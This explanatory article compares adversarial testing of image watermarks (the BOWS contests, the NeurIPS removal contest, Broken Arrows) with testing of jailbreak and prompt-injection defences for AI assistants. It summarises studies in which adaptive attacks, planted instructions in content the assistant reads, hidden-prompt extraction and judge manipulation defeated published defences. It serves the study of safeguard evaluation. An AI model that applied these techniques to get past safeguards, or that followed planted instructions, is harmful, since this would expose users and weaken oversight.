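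In the oracle scenario, the most secure watermark depends on how much image damage the adversary will accept. Broken Arrows is the most secure of the three if the image must stay at 35 dB or better, but VideoSeal is if more damage is acceptable. TrustMark is the least secure at 28 dB and above. The order changes because the two attacks have different targets. WmForger, which uses a network to assess the image, worked best against TrustMark, less well against VideoSeal and not at all against Broken Arrows. The other attack smooths away the middle range of image detail, where much of the Broken Arrows signal lies. An evaluator who had tried only WmForger would have concluded that Broken Arrows was unbreakable in this scenario.

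### What the comparison left out

Gesny and Giboulot conclude that the older design is more secure than the modern ones and about as robust. The gaps in the white-box and black-box scenarios are far too large to be due to chance, but 200 images are too few to establish smaller differences. VideoSeal's small lead in the blind scenario, for example, could easily be chance. An attack that failed on all 200 images could still succeed on up to 1.5 percent of similar images, at 95 percent confidence. The sample is also too small to check a false-alarm rate of one in a million, so that figure relies on the formula and the correction to the networks' outputs.

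The claim about robustness is weaker, because the test had no crops, rotations or changes of perspective. Gesny and Giboulot left these out because, they argue, a designer can make any watermark more resistant to them, for instance by dividing the image into patches or adding a signal that helps the detector realign it. But people receive a watermark as it is, without those possible improvements. Gesny and Giboulot acknowledge that the modern methods usually handle such changes. The Broken Arrows detector would probably have done badly, because it reads particular wavelet values and nothing in the tested version realigns a rotated picture. Adding a realignment signal would also give the adversary something new to attack.

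Gesny and Giboulot measured quality only by PSNR because they wanted every watermark to have the same power, which PSNR measures. However, PSNR is a poor guide to what people notice. At 40 dB, the error could be 2.6 grey levels everywhere, which is hard to see, or 26 levels in 1 percent of the picture, which might be a face. This mismatch matters most for attacks that redraw an image. A redrawn picture can look good while differing from the original in thousands of small details, so a PSNR of 30 dB may make the watermark seem harder to remove than it is. JPEG Trust, which runs a public watermarking benchmark, judges the quality of marked images by five measures, including two that model what people can see, but its robustness test uses a fixed list of attacks.

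The most serious omission is that Gesny and Giboulot's test never measured key security, although the word "security" appears throughout the paper. They drew a new key for every image, so the results don't depend on one lucky or unlucky key. But an adversary could have collected all 200 images without learning anything useful about the next one.

A provider could hardly run a watermark this way, because the detector would have to try a separate key for every marked picture. Real systems reuse keys. Leaving out key reuse also favours Broken Arrows, because contestants in BOWS-2 found its flaws when the key was reused. An evaluator could keep the statistical advantage by marking several batches of images, each with its own key, and letting the adversary collect images from the same batch as the target.

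### BOWS, with the design secret and then published

The European research network ECRYPT ran the first BOWS ("Break Our Watermarking System") contest from December 2005 to June 2006. Its organisers, Mauro Barni and Alessandro Piva, wanted to find out whether keeping a watermark's design secret helps protect it. They describe the rules and results in ECRYPT's *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge* (2007).

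Contestants downloaded three watermarked greyscale pictures (Strawberry, Wood Path and Church) with PSNRs between 42 and 46 dB. They had to erase the mark from all three while keeping each picture's PSNR at 30 dB or higher. They could upload their attempts to a website, which showed the PSNR and whether the detector still found the mark. For the first three months, they did not know which watermark they were attacking. The organisers then named the published method, by Miller, Doërr and Cox, and ran the contest for another three months.

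| | Design secret | Design published |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses that sent images | Over 300 | Over 100 |
| Images uploaded | 72,074 | 721,734 |
| Uploads that erased the mark at 30 dB or better | 10,034 (13.9%) | 20,666 (2.9%) |
| People who succeeded on all three pictures | 10 | 17 |
| Best average quality | 39.2 dB | 58.1 dB |

Many of the uploads counted in the third row were probes, which contestants sent to learn from the detector's output and did not expect to pass. The percentages in that row are therefore not attack success rates, and they don't show that publishing the design made the watermark safer. The last row is a better guide to the danger. The best attack in the second half changed the pictures almost nine times less than the best attack in the first.

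The organisers' results don't support crediting this improvement to the published design. Andreas Westfeld, who achieved the 58.1 dB, said he made only limited use of the design and that it mainly saved him time. A group at the University of Vigo got a comparable result without using it. Apart from Westfeld's entries, the best result after publication was 36.8 dB, which is worse than the winning entry from the months when the design was secret.

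BOWS had a basic flaw as an experiment on adversary knowledge, because its results can't separate the effect of knowing the design from the effects of other changes. Contestants in the second half had the design, but they also had three more months of experience and sent ten times as many images. Comparing two groups of contestants working at the same time, one with the design and one without, would have measured the effect of knowledge better.

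Barni and Piva concluded that knowing a watermark's design makes removal much faster but probably doesn't improve the quality of the result much. An attacker who knows nothing about where the mark lies could need weeks to get above 50 dB on a single picture. They also argued that someone who doesn't know the design cannot discover the key. That claim seems too strong now that Quiring and colleagues have trained a usable imitation of the Broken Arrows detector while knowing very little about its design, although having an imitation is not the same as having the key.

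Access to the detector had a clearer effect. At first the website accepted 30 uploads a day, and contestants cleared only Strawberry. The organisers then raised the limit to 5,000 a day to allow sensitivity attacks, which query the detector repeatedly. In the second half, Westfeld sent so many images that the organisers had to bring in a limit of 3,000. The organisers report in *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest* (Piva and Barni, 2007) that the sensitivity attack was the most successful.

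### BOWS-2 and the reused key

ECRYPT held the second contest between 17 July 2007 and 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. The contest targeted Broken Arrows and had three episodes. In the first, each internet address could query the detector 30 times a day. The organisers lifted that limit in the second episode to allow sensitivity attacks. Broken Arrows had countermeasures against such attacks, but *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) describes how a contestant bypassed them. Each query could reveal up to one bit of information about the watermark.

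Broken Arrows proved very robust in the first episode. In the second and third, contestants could also study many pictures marked with the same key, which neither the first BOWS nor the 2026 comparison allowed. In *Better security levels for broken arrows* (2010), Furon, one of the watermark's two designers, and co-authors Xie and Fontaine considered the flaws that came to light serious enough to rule out using the watermark for fingerprinting, in which a seller marks each buyer's copy differently to trace leaks.

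Xie and colleagues proposed changing how the embedder inserts the mark and adjusting its settings so that it leaves a lighter trace. According to the paper's abstract, published by SPIE, the optics society, these measures were enough to counter the two published attacks on the key that the team had taken as the threat. The repaired version would need testing against new attacks before anyone could call its key secure.

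The good results in the 2026 comparison don't show whether the flaws found in 2008 persist, because Gesny and Giboulot used different numbers of cones and dimensions from the contest version and never reused a key. Together, the two sets of results suggest that Broken Arrows is hard to erase from one picture and that reusing a key across many pictures is risky.

### Erasing the Invisible

"Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested different levels of knowledge in two parallel tracks instead of in stages. In the black-box track, contestants received watermarked images and no information about the method. According to the competition's rules, each image in the beige-box track came with a label naming its watermarking method. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) adds that contestants did not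 know the method's parameters. Each track had 300 images. Contestants uploaded their altered images and received a score that combined watermark removal with image quality. The detectors ran at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a thousand times the rate in the Broken Arrows comparison.

Ding, An and colleagues report 2,722 submissions from 298 teams in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89 percent of the images while keeping image quality high. People checked the final rankings, which makes the finding about quality more convincing than PSNR alone would.

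Running two tracks at once avoids the main flaw of BOWS, since nobody in the second track had months of extra practice. But teams could enter both tracks and carry over what they learned, so the groups were not really separate. The 89 percent figure also covers both tracks together, so it doesn't measure how much the labels helped. It does show that hiding the method's name was not enough to protect these watermarks.

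"Black-box" attackers in the NeurIPS competition got much less feedback than the one in Gesny and Giboulot's study. Gesny and Giboulot's adversary knew that the answers came from the real detector and could ask about one image 2,000 times. A NeurIPS team could get at most five scores a day in each track, and each score summed up a whole folder of images. All 298 teams together sent fewer submissions during the whole competition than one BOWS contestant could upload in a day. The top teams succeeded with little feedback, so their results are more worrying for a provider that limits queries to its detector.

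### When somebody wins and when nobody does

A contest is most informative when somebody wins, because a winning entry proves that the watermark can fail at a stated level of damage and with a stated kind of access. A win is weaker evidence of how much effort an attack takes. The best BOWS entries covered only three pictures, and contestants sent hundreds of thousands of images to the detector, so a pirate with a large library might have found the same approach impractical. The NeurIPS result, with 300 images per track and few submissions, is better evidence that an attack would work on a large scale, but neither result shows that anybody learned a key.

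If nobody wins a contest, the result depends heavily on who took part and for how long. BOWS nearly produced a misleading result for this reason. Most of the successful entries in its first half arrived in the last three or four days, after the organisers had raised the upload limit. If they had kept the limit at 30 uploads and closed the contest early, they might have reported that a worldwide attack had failed to remove the watermark from the three pictures.

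The number of contestants who fail to break a watermark is weak evidence that it is secure, because contestants aren't a random sample of possible attackers. They are volunteers, and they often share methods and teachers. The 17 people who succeeded in the second half of BOWS came from only six institutes. If 298 teams were a random sample and all failed, we could say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 1 percent of attackers could succeed. An adversary with a valuable attack may also prefer to keep it secret, since the whole prize fund at NeurIPS was $7,000.

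Security also depends on the best attacker, whom a sample of attackers can easily miss. Without Westfeld, the best result in the second half of BOWS would have been 36.8 dB instead of 58.1 dB, a change to the pictures more than 11 times as large. With the same watermark, the same rules and nearly as many contestants, the organisers would have formed a much better opinion of the watermark.

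## Testing jailbreak and prompt-injection defences against adaptive adversaries

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections usually have no key, and testing their adversarial security means looking for an input that gets past them. A static test set measures only robustness, so the evaluator also needs an adaptive adversary, who changes the attack in response to the defence. Since 2025 several groups have run both kinds of test on the same systems, and in many cases adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded against systems that stopped nearly all the static ones.

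### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences. Each defence adds wording to the prompt, trains the model on example attacks, screens inputs or outputs with a separate filter, or relies on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The automated attacks revised each attempt based on the system's response. Over 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a contest.

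Much of this testing took place in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI assistant handles email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. Each test case pairs an ordinary request from the user with a harmful task that an attacker has planted in something the assistant reads. One of the 12 defences, Spotlighting, marks off trusted from untrusted text in the prompt. AgentDojo's own static attack succeeded against it as little as 1 percent of the time, while the automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

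Both figures depend on the language model behind the assistant:

| Language model | Static attack, no defence | Static attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences, is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injections. The 1 percent figure is for MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting added. On Gemini and ordinary Llama, the static attack got past Spotlighting 28 percent of the time, which should have worried a buyer even without an adaptive test.

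On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so a static test would have given a perfect score even to a defence that did nothing. The adaptive attack succeeded 75 percent of the time with no defence and between 47 and 81 percent of the time with each of seven defences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on wording do not improve on the undefended model, but Spotlighting lowered the rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. On 80 test cases that is about 22 fewer successes, which chance would not easily explain. An adaptive test can therefore also show that a defence helps.

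With the filter PIGuard, the adaptive attack on Gemini succeeded 71 percent of the time, the lowest rate for that model. But the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed also fell, from 74 to 39 percent. It is unclear whether PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

### The same comparison on a smaller model

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. For each defence, it compared the highest success rate of any static attack with the highest of any of six adaptive attacks. The average across defences was 21.7 percent for static attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had looked strong against static attacks but let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones.

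It is unclear how much of this rise the adaptive attacks caused. The static tests covered 420 cases. To save computing time, the researchers ran the adaptive tests on only 40, chosen from cases in which a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. Some of the rise may therefore come from testing more vulnerable cases. The small sample also makes the estimate imprecise, since a measured rate of 50 percent in 40 cases is consistent with a true rate from about 34 to 66 percent.

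Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same 40 cases avoids the selection problem. The figures in the next table are averages over all attacks of each kind, so they are lower than those for the best attack.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Static attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

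The three defences performed almost equally against static attacks, and each seemed to stop about nine in ten, so a buyer with only those results would have had little reason to prefer one. Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard made no difference, while MetaSecAlign still stopped more than half of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Attacks made for one model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an earlier test of this kind in January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It used AgentDojo to test an assistant based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted known attacks better than most models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time.

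The team developed these attacks on some of the user's tasks and measured them on others. Nasr and colleagues' automated search, by contrast, could refine its attacks on the same case used to score them. For prompt injection, the CAISI design is more realistic, because an attacker who plants text in a web page rarely sees what the victim has asked the assistant to do. The new attacks also worked in parts of AgentDojo that the team had not used to develop them.

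CAISI also tested repeated attempts and found that the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion times. But a fifth of the attacks still failed after 25 attempts, so the chance of success must have varied greatly from case to case, with some attacks working almost every time and others almost never. The 57 percent average hides this variation, as well as differences in the seriousness of the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

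### What a success rate counts

A public contest at the end of 2025 produced much lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

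These rates are not comparable with the 90 percent and more that Nasr and colleagues achieved. The contest's rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, including beginners' efforts and first drafts. In the automated search, a test case counted as a success if any attempt worked. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the assistant's final answer. Other ways of counting give very different results for the same two models:

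| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met every condition | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that achieved the harmful action, whether or not they hid it | About 2% | About 16% |
| Successful attacks from the contest that worked in a later rerun | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 does best by all four ways of counting, but its attack success rate ranges from 0.5 to 35 percent depending on which one is used. A company that wants to know how often an average attempt will succeed needs the 0.5 percent figure, while the 35 percent figure is more useful for judging what a determined group could achieve.

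Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to this kind of attack, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Both advantages should raise the rates, but averaging over hundreds of people of mixed ability lowers them, so a skilled attacker might exceed them. Successes also kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

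*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that reported an 89 percent success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31 percent for a rival, but counted successes differently for each. The first figure came from generating 392 responses to each forbidden request and judging the most promising one, while the second came from judging a single response. If each response had only a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would contain at least one harmful response 98 percent of the time.

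They also sent 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak. After 50 tries each, 83 percent had received at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 percent on the same model. Evaluators should therefore credit an adaptive attack only if it succeeds more often than plain repetition with the same number of tries.

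Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly calls 2 percent of harmless answers harmful, and its errors are independent, then 50 harmless answers will produce at least one false success 64 percent of the time. Even with single tries, an imperfect judge distorts the rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

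$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

With a true rate of 1 percent, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the measured rate would be 5.9 percent, mostly from false positives. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a judge can be equally accurate overall on two systems and still bias the comparison between them. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent.

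Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, found that when a language model acts as the judge, the text under review can manipulate its score. An automated attack that optimises for that score may learn to fool the judge instead of the defence. Nasr and colleagues saw one of their programs exploit a scoring rule in this way, and checked all the successful attacks by hand.

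### Looking for a key

The entropy of a watermark key can be calculated. If the key leaks, every item marked with it is exposed, but its owner can replace it. No part of a typical language-model defence has all three of these properties, but three parts are worth considering.

An adversary can use queries to learn about a defence's decision boundary, which separates the inputs it stops from those it lets through, much as they could learn about a key. But training produced the boundary, so there is no list of equally likely alternatives from which to calculate its entropy. Other models may also have similar boundaries. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 percent of them worked on each of the other models. An adversary who has beaten one company's strong model therefore already knows a lot about how to attack other companies' weaker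 ones, an advantage that learning one company's watermark key would not give.

A filter's threshold is a better-defined secret, but a very small one. A threshold between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has about a thousand possible values, or 10 bits. The owner can't choose freely among them, because most would block too many harmless inputs or too few attacks. The adversary also doesn't need the exact value, since any input that scores well below the threshold gets through. Bas and Furon define effective key length by how hard it is to find a key that works well enough, and by that measure the threshold's key length is close to zero.

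A hidden prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model without showing them to users, comes closest to a cryptographic key, because someone chooses it and can replace it, and an adversary can try to extract it. Keeping it secret may not protect much. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same action both times. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues beat MELON in 76 percent of cases without knowing about the defence and in 95 percent with full knowledge of it. Secrecy therefore lowered the attackers' success rate by 19 percentage points, whereas a good key would have kept it near zero for anyone who didn't have the key.

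Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, uses a secret key, which is a string that a checking model must be able to repeat after reading the suspect text. The team defeated this defence too. The example they printed doesn't contain the key, so changing the key regularly would probably not have helped.

An evaluator can still measure how fast a hidden prompt leaks, but this only shows how well the prompt is kept secret. The defence may fail even if the prompt stays secret.

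### Information leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply the idea of leakage to language models. Let $T$ be what the adversary wants to find out, and let $Z$ be everything that one query shows them. That always includes the answer, and sometimes the model's visible reasoning or the probabilities of its words. The leakage is the mutual information $I(Z;T)$, the quantity that also measures how much marked images reveal about a key. Their main formula says that an adversary who accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$ needs at least this many queries:

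$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

For a failure probability of 1 percent, the numerator is about 6.6 bits. The adversary then needs at least 660 queries if each leaks a hundredth of a bit, but 66 may be enough if each leaks a tenth.

The formula is wrong as a general limit. Suppose that $T$ is either yes or no with even odds, and that a single query reveals it. The leakage is then one bit, and the formula gives a minimum of seven queries when one is enough. The proof puts an upper limit on the adversary's remaining uncertainty and then treats it as a lower limit on the information the adversary needs. The formula makes more sense as a rough scaling rule, because when each answer is a weak, independent clue to a fixed yes-or-no fact, the number of queries needed does grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and shrink as the leakage rises.

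A related formula in the paper is sounder, and it is the closest counterpart to key leakage. If the secret is one of $K$ equally likely hidden prompts, and no query at any stage can leak more than $I$ bits, then

$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

For a prompt with 100 bits of entropy, a failure probability of 5 percent and a leakage of half a bit per query, the adversary needs at least 188 queries.

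Applying this to a real prompt is harder. Kaneko and Baldwin take $K$ to be the number of all possible strings of a given length. Most such strings are gibberish, so a prompt in ordinary English is much easier to guess than a random string, and the true minimum is lower. Their experiments also counted a hidden prompt as extracted when the adversary's version scored at least 0.80 for overlap with the original. Many slightly wrong prompts would pass, just as a slightly wrong key can still detect a watermark.

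The experiments covered seven models and three goals: extracting hidden prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering material that a model had been trained to forget. Adaptive attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw word probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. Doubling the information leaked roughly halved the number of queries, but not for attacks that did not use the responses. Extra information helps only an adversary who acts on it, so a static test set can't measure how much displaying word probabilities helps attackers.

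However, the measured leakage is not a safe basis for a query limit. The researchers estimated it with three methods, each of which gives a lower bound on the true value, and kept the highest. They call this estimate conservative, but if the true leakage is higher, an attacker needs fewer queries than the formula predicts.

The comparison with key leakage fails most clearly for jailbreaks, where $T$ is whether the attempt succeeds. The adversary can usually learn this by reading the answer, but their goal is to make the attempt succeed. A flat refusal tells them with certainty that it failed, but may give no clue about what to try next. Finding the key is most of the work of attacking a watermark, whereas someone who has found one successful jailbreak may have to start again for the next request.

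### Adaptive results depend on the tester

As in the watermark contests, a failed attack proves little about a defence's security, because a better attacker might have succeeded. An adaptive attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the defence's vulnerability on the cases tested, provided the judge correctly identified which attacks succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues showed how far an automated search can underestimate a defence's vulnerability. Using up to 800 queries for each of 29 combinations of defence, model and task, their search succeeded on 69 percent of them. The human contestants together succeeded on all 29. However, this compares a single run of a program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, and only one of the three people who tried all 29 did better than the program. The program also relied on a 2025 language model, and the same search with a current one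 would probably do better.

The figures from He and colleagues are probably too low as well. At least one static attack had succeeded against the undefended model in each of the 40 cases, and the tests left no randomness in the model's answers, so an adversary who reused those attacks could have succeeded in all 40. The automated search, which the researchers modelled on the one from October 2025, succeeded in only 57.5 percent.

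Differences between testers may also explain why the two studies disagree about MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96 percent of the time in the first study and 12.5 percent of the time in the second. The studies used different language models, test cases and budgets. The second figure is also an average over six attacks, whereas a real adversary would use whichever worked best. These figures don't show how secure MetaSecAlign would be in a new product.

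Favourable results call for the same caution. He and colleagues also propose a defence, which trains the assistant to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The most effective of their six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 3 of the 40 cases on Qwen3-4B. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 20 percent for that attack, and a stronger attack could succeed more often. The test was adaptive, but the defence's designers ran it, and most of the defences that failed in October 2025 had also done well in their designers' own tests.

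Both studies left out defences that make the assistant plan its actions before it reads any outside material. Planted instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed automatically in most of the test cases. However, an assistant with this kind of defence can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. The results are strong evidence against defences in which a model reads the attacker's text and then decides what to do, but they don't show that every possible defence would fail.

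Successful attacks also go out of date. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models in the 2025 contest, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Strong models will easily pass a static test set built from attacks on weak models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests partly because they produce new attacks on models that already resist the known ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers had held the contest five more times by August 2026.

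### When the cost of an attack matters

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. One objection to these tests is that real misusers have limited computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography. But they argue that a defence does not have that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

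The reply is convincing for most of their AgentDojo results, because those attacks needed far less computation than a day on a cluster. Excluding failures, which used all 800 queries, the automated search took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. A patient person could type that many attempts in a day or two.

It is more reasonable to object to the attackers' access than to their computing power. The search had access to the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking, and some of the other automated attacks used word probabilities that many services don't reveal. An outsider may have neither. The human contestants got less feedback and did not know which defence they faced, if any, but they could still watch the assistant's actions. An attacker who sends a malicious email to a stranger can't watch the stranger's assistant, although they may be able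 to practise on their own copy of it.

The number of queries an attack needs still matters when failed attempts have consequences. PIGuard raised the median number of queries on Gemini from 13 to 46. If the provider noticed every attempt and closed an account after 20, the typical successful attack would need one account without the filter and three with it. Needing two more accounts would not stop a criminal with a valuable target, but it might make small frauds against thousands of people unprofitable. A filter also stops people who only copy old attacks. Whether these benefits justify the filter depends on how many ordinary tasks it blocks.

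The difficulty of finding an attack protects a system much less when one success is enough to cause serious harm, or when others can copy the attack. The first attacker may need great skill and thousands of attempts, but others can reuse the attack without either. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one contestant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

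## Reporting the results and checking a published claim

Most people who rely on a safeguard test see only a few figures from it. "No successes in 100,000 attempts" could describe random typing errors, old attack prompts or months of work by skilled attackers, and each would support a different conclusion. Published guidance covers most of what a report must state to prevent this confusion, but much of it leaves the choice of test to the developer.

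### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers of misuse safeguards take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally with the threat actors considered and the assumptions made.
2. List the safeguards, including any that keep dangerous users out altogether and any that maintain the others over time.
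3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification.

As the institute summarises them, none of these steps strictly requires an adaptive adversary. For step 3, it lists red-teaming, static tests on existing datasets and automated tests with AI as possible evidence, without ranking them. A developer could therefore cite a low success rate for old jailbreaks as evidence, although defences that stopped nearly all such prompts have often failed against adaptive attacks. Step 4 comes closer to requiring an adaptive adversary, because the institute gives new jailbreaks as a reason to reassess, but a developer could respond just by adding the new jailbreaks to the static test set.

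The requirement stated in step 1 can close this gap. If that requirement is to stop people who will experiment with the safeguards, static results can't show that the safeguards meet it, and a reviewer at step 5 should reject those results as insufficient. The institute also considers it important for third parties to gather the evidence or assess the developer's evidence.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

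Adaptive testing is central to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which follows the five steps for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm.

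The developer asks experts for a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers then try to get useful answers with any inputs they like. Each answer receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. Banning accounts would interrupt the search, so the main test instead adds the time a red-teamer would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to open new accounts.

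Suppose a novice would make $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and would have a probability $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ of success after $t$ days. If getting past the safeguards for $r$ requests takes $E(r)$ extra days, the novice reaches the same probability of success later:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Some novices will give up before then. With $a$ attempts a year, damage $D$ per success and a probability density $f_T(t)$ for how long people are willing to try, the expected annual damage is

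$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ for the protected assistant and for a world without the assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make 20 attempts a year and an unprotected assistant gives anyone who persists for 30 days a 10 percent chance of success. If half of them persist that long, there will be one success a year on average. Safeguards that add 60 days raise the requirement to 90 days. If only one novice in 20 would persist for 90 days, the average falls to 0.1. Without any assistant, the work might take 150 days, and if one novice in 100 would persist that long, the average would be 0.02. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.08 successes a year.

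(The paper's printed formula for a world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. In this example that would give an added risk of −0.9, as if releasing the assistant prevented attacks. The paper's own definitions call for the curve without an assistant.)

The model compares red-team hours with how long attackers will persist, which makes the hours more meaningful than a bare total. But nobody can measure that persistence well, and the model's estimate depends on it. If one novice in 10 would persist for 90 days, the protected assistant would add 0.18 successes a year instead of 0.08. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

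The time figures also mean little unless the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to have the same information and resources as real attackers, including a budget and access to jailbreaks sold on black markets. Contractors should receive a wage and a bonus for success but own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to pass.

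A universal jailbreak, which unblocks nearly every harmful request, is the hardest case for the model because $E(r)$ is close to zero for anyone who gets a copy. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend testing throughout deployment and correcting any dangerous weakness within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. That delay comes from example settings in which attackers need a long time to finish, and they leave open what to do about harms that take only a few requests.

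### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) separates routine processing from deliberate attack. Under robustness, it first lists typical processing such as noise, compression, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. It then lists malicious "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks" on the marks. The code therefore counts regeneration, which means redrawing content with a generative model, as an attack, while Gesny and Giboulot grouped it with JPEG compression.

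Companies that sign the code promise that their marks will be robust to typical processing, but they promise only to assess adversarial robustness against malicious behaviour. Under a more general sentence in the code, marks should perform as intended in both cases, as far as is technically feasible. The code sets no numerical threshold for either.

Under the code, each company chooses which attacks are plausible enough to consider. It must test before release and regularly afterwards, but it may use its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Red-teaming by independent experts is optional. The code requires testing against malicious behaviour but does not explicitly require an attacker who adapts, so a company might try to comply by testing against a fixed list of published removal attacks.

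Two other details of the code could make the results hard to interpret. First, its quality requirements apply to all of a product's marks together, so a picture might pass because its signed metadata survived, even if its watermark didn't. Second, it specifies the same performance metrics under attack as for untouched content, such as error rate. The glossary defines error rate as the chance of wrongly labelling content as AI-generated, but an attacker who removes a watermark causes the opposite error, where AI-generated content goes undetected. A useful report would give both error rates for each mark separately.

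The code's measures for providers don't include a test of how many marked outputs it takes to reveal a watermark's key. Under the code, companies should protect the private keys that sign metadata, and secure access to the detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. The code also mentions copying, which covers some forgery, but testing whether an attacker can copy a mark from one image doesn't test whether they can learn the key from thousands.

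### What a report should state

Stating the success criterion is as important as describing the attacker. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over testing against abstract social biases or ethical principles. With a clear specification, two people who read the same answer are more likely to agree on whether the safeguard failed.

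The table combines this advice with the other published guidance and with two earlier papers on measurement.

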